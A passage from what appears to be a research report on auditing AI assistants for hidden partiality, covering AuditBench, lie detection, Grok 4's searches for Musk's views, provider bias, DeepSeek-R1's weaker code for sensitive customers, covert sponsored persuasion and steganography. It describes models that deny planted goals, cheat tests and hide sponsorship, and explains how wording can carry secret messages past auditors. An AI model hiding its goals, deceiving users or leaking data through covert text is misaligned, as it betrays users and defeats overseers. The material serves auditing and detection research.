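The benchmark's white-box tools included several ways of making a model's activations readable. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features that people can label, such as "AI governance". Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations, for example one associated with honesty. In a later comparison in *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the best white-box tool reached 44%, better than chat but well below the scaffolded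 tools.

This surprised people, because the models had been trained not to confess when questioned but had not been trained to hide anything from white-box tools. A commenter on the *AuditBench* post had expected this to give white-box tools an advantage, and called the result a meaningful setback for this use of interpretability. Another replied that the result was mainly evidence against today's tools, since researchers have explored only a small part of what white-box access makes possible.

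The tools often found relevant evidence, but the investigator failed to use it. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they did not engage in, and the investigator followed these false leads. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, steering lowered the success rate by 11 points.

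Investigators can also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries correctly described one model as growing more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, but investigators took this for flattery. White-box tools sometimes helped. On a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, activation oracles raised the number of correct runs from 1 in 16 to 14 in 16, though two scaffolded black-box tools reached 15 in 16.

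The test models may also have put white-box tools at a disadvantage. *How to train your model organism* proposes five checks for such models, and AuditBench reported one of them, how often the behaviour appears. The other four test whether training has damaged the model's knowledge, conversation, written reasoning or activations. In a separate collection of 19 small models, one white-box tool revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). If AuditBench's training did similar damage, some white-box tools might do better on undamaged models. But the test models could also have made white-box tools look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues themselves note that narrow extra training of this sort leaves distinctive traces in activations, while a preference that a model acquired gradually might not.

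### What the success rates are worth

Allowing ten guesses sets a low bar. If an investigator always used all ten and got one right in 58% of runs, about 94 of every 100 guesses would be wrong. The investigator ranks its guesses, but the score ignores the order. For the homeowner, a report listing ten things that might be wrong with the assistant, perhaps including a preference for Firm A, would justify little more than a closer look. *Distill to Detect* (2026) requires the same type of investigator to name the exact preference in its final report, such as a preference for Fanta. Saying only that the model seems biased counts as a failure. But this investigator is directed from the start to look for a preference.

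The scores also don't measure false alarms, since all 56 models have hidden behaviours. Audits that include clean models are rarer. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two benign ones. Two clean models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal their sabotage.

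A stronger investigator might do considerably better than Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a modest model even when the benchmark appeared. A more capable model should neglect its tools and misread evidence less often, but it is less clear how much capability helps when the behaviour never shows up in the conversation. The follow-ups have not answered this, because both Shenoy and colleagues and *Distill to Detect* kept the standard investigator design.

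Some of the behaviours also may not have taken hold firmly. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against preregistered criteria. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts designed to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval for its increase over the unmodified original had to stay above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed. Secret loyalty to Russia, flattery and self-promotion were among the behaviours that failed.

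These were smaller versions built on Qwen3-14B, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the Llama models behind the success rates above. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 Llama models exceeded the original on the team's own measure, and their investigator easily spotted flattery and self-promotion. Still, the screening is a reason for caution about the hardest cases. When an auditor misses a loyalty that the model seldom acts on, a weak test model may be as much the cause as a weak audit.

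### Asking a model whether it told the truth

A simpler approach is to ask the model about its behaviour and judge whether the answer is a lie. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each with a hidden goal that it denies. The models were asked about goals they had and goals they didn't, so the same denial was a lie from one model and true from another. A reader could not tell from the transcript which denials were lies.

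They then added a follow-up such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and calculated a self-report score by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No". They also trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on about 163,000 conversations labelled for false statements. Self-report reached a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, and the main probe reached 0.908.

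Goyal and colleagues measured their lie detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector that scores answers needs a threshold above which it calls an answer a lie. Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers. The curve plots the share of lies caught against the share of honest answers flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

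But an auditor has to choose one threshold, usually one with few false alarms. Thresholds that flag at most 2% of honest answers cover only a fiftieth of the curve's width, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still do poorly there. At a 2% false-alarm rate, asking the model caught only about 39% of the lies. This is roughly in line with the 45% or so that an AUROC of 0.913 would imply if the scores of lies and honest answers followed two bell curves of equal width. If 1 denial in 100 were a lie, about one in six of the alarms from a detector with these rates would be correct.

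The self-report score depends on token probabilities, which users can't see by reading the model's answers. If a question about Firm A raised the probability of "No" from 1% to 5%, the visible answer would almost always still be "Yes".

Earlier results were much less encouraging. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something and tested four lie detectors on them. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so chance level is 0.5. The three detectors that rely on probabilities or activations scored 0.81 to 0.85 when ordinary models lied on instruction, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. The fourth, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed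 the hidden belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues took seven of their eight models from this work, so better detectors probably explain some of the improvement. Their probes were more elaborate and had far more training data. The results aren't directly comparable, though, because AUROC, unlike balanced accuracy, doesn't penalise a badly chosen threshold. They also removed many doubtful cases by keeping only the lies that a monitor of the written reasoning had flagged and the honest denials that it had not flagged.

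Lie detection also has a more basic limit. A model lies only if it represents the truth internally and states the opposite, and Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that earlier test models, including AuditBench's, did so. A model may have learned to deny a behaviour without internally representing that it has the behaviour. Even a perfect lie detector would then pass a model that still favours Firm A.

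Hollinsworth and colleagues' eighth model resembles the boiler assistant. When its system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, it steers users who ask about renting computer chips towards one fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. It behaves normally for users on the free tier. Among enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. Among free users, the same denials triggered the probe only 2% of the time, no more often than honest answers did. The researchers suggest that the model in its free-tier role may not represent itself as having the goal of promoting the provider. An auditor testing from a free account could therefore miss the goal even with full access to the model's activations.

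### Whether black-box audits can be enough

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on prompts in their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that white-box access lets auditors mount stronger attacks, interpret what happens inside a model and retrain it to bring out hidden behaviours. They also call for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results, so that auditors can examine how a model was developed and choose better tests. They conclude that both kinds of access allow much more scrutiny than black-box access alone, and that auditors should disclose which access they had.

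AuditBench gives little support to the part of Casper's view about interpretation. A weak investigator did better with good black-box tools than with good white-box tools, and neither kind helped on the hardest models. A supporter of Casper could fairly answer that the investigator's ability limited the results, and that the best black-box tools also need more access than outside auditors usually have.

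The case for retraining is stronger. Shenoy and colleagues trained many variants of a model with known behaviours, then trained a single small add-on that makes each variant describe its own behaviour. The add-on gave the standard investigator a success rate of 59% on AuditBench's models, which it had not been trained on. That was six points ahead of the best competing tool in their comparison, but only one point ahead of the 58.0% that AuditBench now reports for its best scaffolded tool. The method requires access to the model's weights. It also works less well if the behaviour was already in the model from which the variants were made, as the preference for Firm A would be if a developer built it in from the start. For two such behaviours, correct descriptions fell from 22–26% of answers to 8–10%.

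Kane and colleagues retrain the suspect model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, allowing only a small part of its weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form picks it up faster than one that doesn't. They tested five pairs of models, each with one model that had a hidden behaviour and one that didn't. This method could tell the two apart, but ten different prompting attacks could not. It also told the original model apart from all seven AuditBench models that had passed the screening. However, the auditor must already suspect the behaviour, and the researchers have not measured how often the method errs. They say it could run through a developer's retraining service without the developer handing over the weights, so an auditor might get this benefit of white-box access without having that access.

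The evidence is clearest for outside-the-box access, such as access to training data. In the 2025 game, every team with training data succeeded, including one that only prompted the model, and the team without it failed. None of AuditBench's 13 tool sets included training data, so its comparison of black-box and white-box tools doesn't test this advantage. How far the advantage extends is uncertain, since Marks and colleagues point out that their data described the invented flaws outright, and a developer's real training data may not.

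## Partiality in assistants already in use

When an assistant is already in public use, nobody has an answer key to check conclusions against, as they would with a test model. If the assistant keeps recommending Firm A, the provider may have sold the firm paid placement and told users so, which is disclosed bias. The preference may also be an accident of training, or somebody may have arranged it without telling users, so that the assistant secretly serves a principal. This last possibility is the hardest to establish from outside, because the recommendations look the same whatever their cause.

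### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with first documenting this. When Howard asked about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of Grok's 64 citations were about Musk's views. In *Grok* (2025), the independent AI researcher Simon Willison traced the discovery back through several earlier posts by other users, then reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt.

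Willison asked Grok which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and demanded a one-word answer. In its displayed reasoning, Grok called the question controversial and noted that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Its searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and it answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok ran similar searches before answering questions about abortion, free speech and immigration, but that it did not mention Musk when someone asked for the best type of mango.

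A reader could have learned nothing from the one-word answer alone. Another user who asked the same question got "Palestine" after Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's. The wording of the question also affected the response. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ignored the one-word limit and produced a long comparison with a table.

An auditor might have become suspicious by comparing many of Grok's answers with Musk's views. Suppose the auditor collects 20 political questions, each with two possible answers, on which Musk has taken a public position. A model that answered at random would agree with him on 18 or more only about once in 5,000 tries. But a model that merely shared his general politics could also agree with him on 18 or more. To rule that out, the auditor would need questions on which Musk differs from his usual allies, or could wait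 for him to change his mind and see whether Grok's answer changed too. This would take weeks, whereas the displayed searches settled the matter in one conversation. Users of assistants that show only a summary of their reasoning, or none of it, may not have such evidence.

Willison found no instruction from xAI to consult Musk's views. Grok repeats its system prompt on request, and the prompt never named Musk. It told Grok to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so looked for Musk's views when someone asked for its own opinion. xAI gave much the same account on 15 July. It said that when asked what it thinks, the model reasons that an AI has no opinions, then looks for what xAI or Musk has said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the system prompt requiring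 independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) provides some independent support for this account. In its experiments, models preferred whichever company supposedly made them, and the preference shifted when researchers assigned them a different identity. Models told that they were Kingo, an invented assistant, strongly preferred its maker, Ramp AI, which was also invented. No developer can have trained them to favour a company that doesn't exist, so a model can favour its maker without anyone having planned it.

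The evidence therefore points to accidental bias, and someone installing a secret loyalty would have been unlikely to leave the searches visible. Still, a model trained to agree with Musk might have produced the same searches, and only xAI has the training records. xAI described a change to the prompt, not to the weights, so the underlying tendency may remain. Users who no longer see searches for Musk's posts have lost their best evidence of that tendency, and the answers may still depend on his views even when no search appears.

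### Comparing an assistant with its peers

Most partial answers don't come with a revealing search, so an auditor needs a standard to compare them with. Questions about politics or a company's reputation have no neutral answer to use as that standard. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) use other companies' models for comparison. They look for "proprietary alignment", meaning behaviour that a provider has shaped to suit its own rules or interests.

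The auditor chooses a target model, a set of peer models from different companies and a subject on which the target might be partial. A language model writes questions on that subject, and the target and its peers answer all of them. The auditor then measures in two ways how much the target's answers differ from the peers' answers.

One measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. For question *q* and model *M*, with *K* models in all, the distance from the peers is

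δ(*q*, *M*) = (1 / (*K* − 1)) × Σ cosine distance(*M*'s answer, each other model's answer).

Cosine distance is zero when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Averaging δ over all the questions gives the model's deviation score. A t-test then checks whether the target's score exceeds its peers' by more than chance would explain.

For the other measure, a judge model rates each answer on a scale from factual to openly censored. The deviation on a question is the target's rating minus the median rating of its peers. If the target's answer about complaints against Firm A gets an 8 and the median for its peers is 2, the deviation is 6. Arbabi and Kerschbaum then take the median deviation over all questions, because a step from 2 to 3 may not mean the same as a step from 8 to 9.

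They applied both measures to eight models and services.

| Questions | Service under audit | Its deviation score | Peers' deviation score | Judge's rating above peers, on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on topics sensitive in China | DeepSeek-R1, from DeepSeek itself | 0.056 | 0.023 | 6 to 7 |
| 100 on topics sensitive in the US | DeepSeek-R1, from DeepSeek itself | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0 |
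| 50 on Meta | Meta's own chatbot | 0.052 | 0.027 | 2.5 to 2.75 |

The American questions serve as a control. If DeepSeek-R1 just wrote differently from other models, it would have stood out on them too. DeepSeek-R1 did not stand out even on the Chinese questions when it ran on Amazon's cloud. The open version of Llama 4, the model behind Meta's chatbot, did not stand out on questions about Meta either. Such a finding therefore applies to a particular service, not to everything that shares its model's name.

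Arbabi and Kerschbaum also tested each of the eight models as the target. On the American questions, the embedding test flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot, although nobody had suspected either of being partial on these. The p-value for Claude was about 1 in 30 million, so the difference was certainly real. But the judges found nothing evasive in either model's answers, and the researchers attributed the result to style. They recommend the embedding test for screening and the judge for confirmation.

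The peers in the study were also mostly Western, and the researchers accept that a different set could give different results. The method cannot detect a preference that all the models share. If all the assistants but one favour Firm A because the same websites praise it, the one that treats the firms equally will look like the outlier. The auditor also has to suspect partiality on a particular subject before testing for it.

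Neither positive result clearly shows an assistant secretly serving someone. China's rules for AI services require them to "adhere to core socialist values", so whom DeepSeek serves on these questions is hardly a secret, even if individual answers don't mention it. Meta's chatbot may be following an undisclosed company policy, but customer service policies commonly require saying little about one's employer. Arbabi and Kerschbaum leave open whether such choices are legitimate.

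A provider has a more direct commercial interest when its model chooses what a customer buys. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 programming scenarios that needed an outside service, such as data storage, for which several companies offer comparable products. They tested ten models with ties to one of those companies and three without. They measured a model's bias as the share of its programs that used the affiliated company's services, minus the same share for the three unaffiliated models.

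The subtraction matters because some services are popular with every model. In one messaging task, Amazon's models wrote code for Amazon's service, and all the others wrote code for Google's. Because other companies' models also chose Google's service, only the choice by Amazon's models suggested partiality. Across all the scenarios, six of the ten affiliated models showed a statistically significant bias, of up to 18.8 percentage points. When models worked as agents and wrote whole sets of files, the bias reached 39.2 points. In the strongest case, a model that had chosen its affiliate's service in the first file also used that company's services in about 90% of later files whose tasks did not depend on the earlier choice.

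That is close to the boiler assistant's preference for Firm A, and it makes the customer dependent on one supplier. But the comparison doesn't show whether the cause is a commercial instruction or a training set that happens to contain a lot of the company's own documentation. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, asked more than 2,000 questions on ten topics and found that Gemini and GPT markedly favoured American entities, while DeepSeek was more balanced. An accident of the training text seems the more likely cause there, since it is hard to name a principal who would gain from a preference spread over so many American brands.

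### DeepSeek-R1's code for sensitive customers

Partiality can also affect work that has nothing to do with opinions or brands. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for customers whom the Chinese government might dislike.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and paired each one with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an industrial control system in Tibet. They sent each pairing five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and a judge model scored the code for security flaws. On 85 responses that a person had also scored, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

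Without any description, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% for the industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this increase of 8.2 percentage points as almost 50%, though the relative increase is about 43%. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote the code. In some of these cases, R1 described Falun Gong as a sensitive group in its reasoning and planned the program in detail, then refused in one line.

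The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description produced 250 programs, so if 27.2% refers to one description, it represents 68 vulnerable programs, against about 48 at the baseline. If the programs are independent, an increase at least that large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. Across 120 descriptions, about two such increases would be expected even if no description had any effect, and the largest is naturally the one that appears in a headline. An increase that recurs whenever a prompt mentions the same group is better evidence, and CrowdStrike reports significant increases for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. In a follow-up, the website R1 built for a Uyghur group repeatedly had severe flaws, including an administration page open to anyone. A site for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

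Comparison with other models would help rule out more ordinary explanations. An unusual customer might distract any model, or the judge might score code more harshly when it mentions Tibet. CrowdStrike tested several Western models but gave only their baseline rates. A commentary on the national security site Lawfare criticized this omission because readers could only assume that these models had done better with the Tibetan control system.

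Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that anyone intended it. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests a possible cause is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour on unrelated ones. Training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line may have given it negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which may then have made its code worse.

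Bayes' rule shows why more data of the same kind would not settle the question:

odds of sabotage against side effect, after the test = odds before × P(result | sabotage) / P(result | side effect).

Both explanations predict worse code for Tibetan customers. If they predict it equally well, the fraction is 1 and the test doesn't change the odds, however small its p-value. The kind of flaw is more informative than the rate. A saboteur would want a working program with a weakness someone could exploit later, preferably the same one each time. In CrowdStrike's example of a Tibetan financial institution, the program had serious security flaws but wasn't valid code, so it would have been of little use to a spy. That favours the side effect, though it is only one example.

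CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals and the flawed code came from the model itself. This seems to conflict with Arbabi and Kerschbaum's finding that the copy on Amazon's cloud answered questions about China much as comparable models did. The two teams set different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. An auditor who found no problem in the Amazon copy's political answers could still have missed flaws in the code it writes.

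### Whether users notice

Chatbots now routinely carry disclosed advertising. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes ChatGPT's advertisements as sponsored units that may appear below a response for some users of the free and cheaper versions. The label on such a unit applies only to that unit, so users cannot tell from it whether the answer above also favours a sponsor.

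An operator could easily arrange such a preference, because many models follow even a gentle instruction to favour a sponsor. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models recommend flights under a system prompt that suggested, but did not require, prioritising certain airlines. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, though it cost nearly twice as much as an equivalent one. In a related test, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%, though Claude recommended the sponsored flight less often than most. Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to 74% of users who seemed wealthy and 27% of those who seemed poor, so an auditor who tested with only one kind of customer could badly misjudge the bias.

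The customer sees only the recommendation, and experiments suggest that few people suspect anything. In an early experiment, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot based on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, with no advertising, unlabelled product placements or labelled ones. Most people who received advertising noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. With GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled placements as more helpful and credible than the one without advertising. In the published version, *Ads That Talk Back*, one participant complained that they had asked the chatbot whether it was paid to advertise and it had answered no.

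Political slant may be easier to notice. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Americans discuss unfamiliar policies and a city budget with a version of GPT-3.5 that was liberal, conservative or neutral. Afterwards, 54% of those given a slanted model said it was biased. But the researchers left the neutral model's figure out of their analysis, so some of the 54% may have been guessing. Those who recognised the slant moved towards the model's position about as much as those who did not, although the researchers warn that their sample may have been too small to show a difference.

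The most informative experiment on shopping is by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A random fifth of the books were sponsored. Afterwards, participants reported whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

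| Form of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranks sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that shows sponsored books first but describes all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

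Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but it still worked on many people who noticed nothing. Only 14.6% of people whose chatbot hid its persuasion reported any bias, compared with 22.3% of those whose chatbot persuaded openly. Judging from the published figures, about 10% of people whose chatbot described all books neutrally also reported bias. A user's suspicion is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is biased. If 1 shopping assistant in 100 had hidden instructions of this kind and the rest behaved like the neutral one, a suspicious user would be right less than 2% of the time.

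The transcripts contained much more evidence than the participants noticed. Chatbots instructed to persuade wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an ordinary one, and 29 more when they were hiding it. When the descriptions were neutral, their lengths barely differed. The choice of a sponsored book was most closely associated with chatbots adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. A homeowner who reads a warm paragraph about Firm A and one cautious line about Firm B may conclude that Firm B's quote is worse. An auditor can swap the letterheads on the two quotes and count the words to check whether the warmer description stays with Firm A's name.

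The experiment covered only one purchase of a cheap product, and people might be more careful when buying something expensive, such as a boiler. But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, and an advertiser who matched products to customers could probably persuade more of them.

### Whether labels help

In the book experiment, sponsored choices were 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging by the published standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. Even a 12-point reduction would have left sponsored choices far above the 26.8% for neutral descriptions. The two groups also took part a few weeks apart, which may have affected the comparison. People can also miss labels. In the study by Tang and colleagues, 51.7% of participants noticed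 the disclosure and two people clicked on it.

A label's effect seems to depend on what it discloses. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, one saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and one saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, which included an order to conceal its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 with the notice alone, and 6.3 with the notice and instructions.

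The AI notice probably failed because it told people what they already knew. At least 98% in every group realised that they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The EU's AI Act has required providers since August 2026 to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but this evidence suggests that such a notice does little to protect them from persuasion. Salvi and colleagues think that their labels marked certain books as sponsored without making people see the chatbot's arguments as sales talk. One experiment measured which book people chose and the other measured political opinion, so the comparison between their labels is only suggestive.

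Disclosure also hurts the party that makes it, so an operator has a reason to disclose as little as the law allows. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had read the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface that exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics reduced the shift in people's beliefs, but it also reduced their trust in the chatbot's advice. Their trust remained lower than the comparison group's even after both groups had learned the chatbot's real incentive.

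Disclosure by the operator depends on the operator's honesty, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such statements to be binding and open to audit. Someone who has secretly arranged for an assistant to favour Firm A will not disclose this on a label, and operators cannot disclose an arrangement they don't know about.

Users can partly protect themselves without knowing whether anyone is steering them. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated part of the flight experiment with ten open models and two from OpenAI, and tested short requests that customers could add to their questions. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open models and to zero in OpenAI's. A homeowner could similarly ask for the boiler quotes side by side, with the price, guarantee and running costs of each. This works best when the assistant's recommendation is biased but the facts in its table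 are complete. It would help less if the assistant left Firm B's longer guarantee out of the table, so the homeowner should still check the table against the original quotes.

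## Secrets hidden in a model's choice of words

An assistant can betray its user in a message that shows no bias. Suppose the homeowner asks it to email Firm A for a better price. The email is polite and accurate, and it mentions neither the homeowner's budget nor Firm B's quote. But the choice of words encodes both, and Firm A knows the code. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called steganography, and trying to detect it is called steganalysis. A compromised assistant could also put the data into a web link, but anyone who looked at the link could see it.

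### How wording can carry a message

At most points in a text, several next words would do. For example, an email could call a price "higher" or "steeper" than expected. A sender and recipient can use this freedom to hide a message if they share a key, a secret rule that gives every token the value 0 or 1. At each step the sender picks an acceptable token whose value matches the next bit of the hidden message. The recipient applies the key to the finished text to read the message, while everyone else sees an ordinary email.

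At one bit per token, a 300-token reply carries 300 bits, enough for two 128-bit encryption keys. An 11-digit phone number takes 37 bits, and a budget of up to £10,000, to the nearest £100, takes 7.

Some points in a text offer less freedom than others. After "Yours", the next word is almost certain to be "sincerely". The freedom at each step is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token,

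*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

A sender who wants the text to keep its usual statistics can hide, on average, no more bits in each token than the entropy of the model's choice. A choice between two equally likely tokens has 1 bit of entropy, while a choice between tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% has only 0.47. Hiding 300 bits in 300 tokens therefore requires an average entropy of at least 1 bit per token.

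Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) showed in *TrojanStego* that a model can learn to hide messages in this way without any special software around it. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a doctored open-weight model. A company runs it on its own computers, believing nothing can leak out, and gives it confidential documents. The attacker then only has to read the reports or emails the company writes with the model.

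Their test models, versions of Llama and Ministral with 8 billion weights, took a four-letter (32-bit) password from the prompt and hid it in their replies. The better model included the whole password in 87% of replies to familiar kinds of prompt and in 56% of replies to unfamiliar ones. When a long passage surrounded the password, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71%, where guessing would give 50%. The models also made many errors with secrets of 40 to 64 bits. The experiment therefore shows that a model can leak a short password in a known place, which is far less information than two encryption keys.

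The hidden passwords also left visible signs. Three readers judged 200 replies, half of them from a compromised model, and their majority verdict was right about 80% of the time. When they saw a compromised reply next to a clean one, they correctly identified the compromised one in 86 to 91% of pairs. They noticed odd spellings and capital letters, which appeared when the natural token had the wrong value. But these readers knew what to look for. Even so, their error rate of about 20% would make nearly all their alarms false if hidden messages were rare.

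### When the text gives nothing away

A better code would not cause spelling mistakes, and theory sets no lower limit on the traces it must leave. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats detection as a statistical test between two explanations of a text. Let *C* stand for ordinary text and *S* for text with a hidden message. Cachin measures security by the KL divergence between them,

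D(*C* ‖ *S*) = Σ P_C(*x*) log₂ [P_C(*x*) / P_S(*x*)],

where the sum runs over all possible texts *x*. A system is ε-secure if this divergence is at most ε bits, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

The definition implies that an auditor who never flags an innocent text will miss a text with a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε). If the code is imperfect, the auditor can do better by examining more texts. For example, if each email adds 0.01 bits of divergence, 100 independent emails add up to 1 bit, and the auditor still misses the channel at least half the time. After 1,000 emails, that minimum falls to about 0.1%.

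An auditor can't detect a perfect code from the text alone. At zero divergence, emails with a hidden message have the same statistics as innocent ones, so an auditor who flags 5% of innocent emails will also flag 5% of those with a message. This holds for a careful reader, a statistical test and any future AI model, regardless of the number of emails. To do better than guessing, the auditor needs more information, such as the ability to re-run the model and check its random choices.

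Such codes can exist because language models normally choose their words partly at random. If "higher" and "steeper" each have a probability of 50%, the model in effect tosses a coin. An encrypted message looks like a series of coin tosses to anyone without the key, so its bits can replace the random tosses, and each word still appears half the time. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates a general theorem by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues that a method is perfectly secure exactly when it comes from a coupling, a way of pairing messages with texts that leaves the overall distribution of each unchanged. The coupling with the lowest entropy carries the most information.

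Wang and Moulin proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that a perfectly secure channel can have a positive capacity, meaning that the amount of hidden information per symbol doesn't have to shrink toward zero as the text gets longer. However, they assumed that each symbol of the text is independent of the others, which is not true of language.

In practice, perfect codes are harder to use. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' method makes some errors and needs too much computation to be practical with a language model's full vocabulary. The method must also control the random choice of each word, whereas a model's weights only set the probabilities. It therefore suits a dishonest provider, or an intruder on the provider's servers, better than someone who can only publish a doctored model.

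Cachin cautions that, although a string of random bits is perfectly hidden among other random bits, no prison warden would let prisoners exchange such strings. The theory's guarantee depends on how well the sender knows what ordinary messages look like.

### Why fine-tuning hides the evidence

An attacker who controls only the weights has to change the model's probabilities, and an auditor can measure the change. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas argue in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) that this measurement doesn't help much. One common test uses the KL divergence between the suspect model and the original. Another uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

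Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular job, changes both numbers. A model fine-tuned to write emails for heating companies differs from the original whether or not it hides anything. The customer therefore learns nothing new from a positive test, because the publisher already advertises the difference.

An unusually large difference might still be suspicious, but Westphal and colleagues calculate that a hidden channel need not cause one. In their example, the most likely token has a probability of 50%, the next has 30%, and the message requires the second. The smallest adjustment that makes the two equally likely has a KL divergence of 0.026 nats. They present this as the change needed to hide 10 bits per token, but hiding that much would usually require a larger one. Ten bits means choosing among 1,024 groups of tokens, and the required group would rarely contain either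 of the two most likely tokens.

The example makes more sense at one bit per token. Half the time the most likely token already encodes the right bit, so the average penalty is about 0.013 nats. The experiments support the argument at this rate. KL divergence and perplexity rose in the compromised models but stayed within the range seen with heavy ordinary fine-tuning, although one set of Ministral models wrote noticeably worse text.

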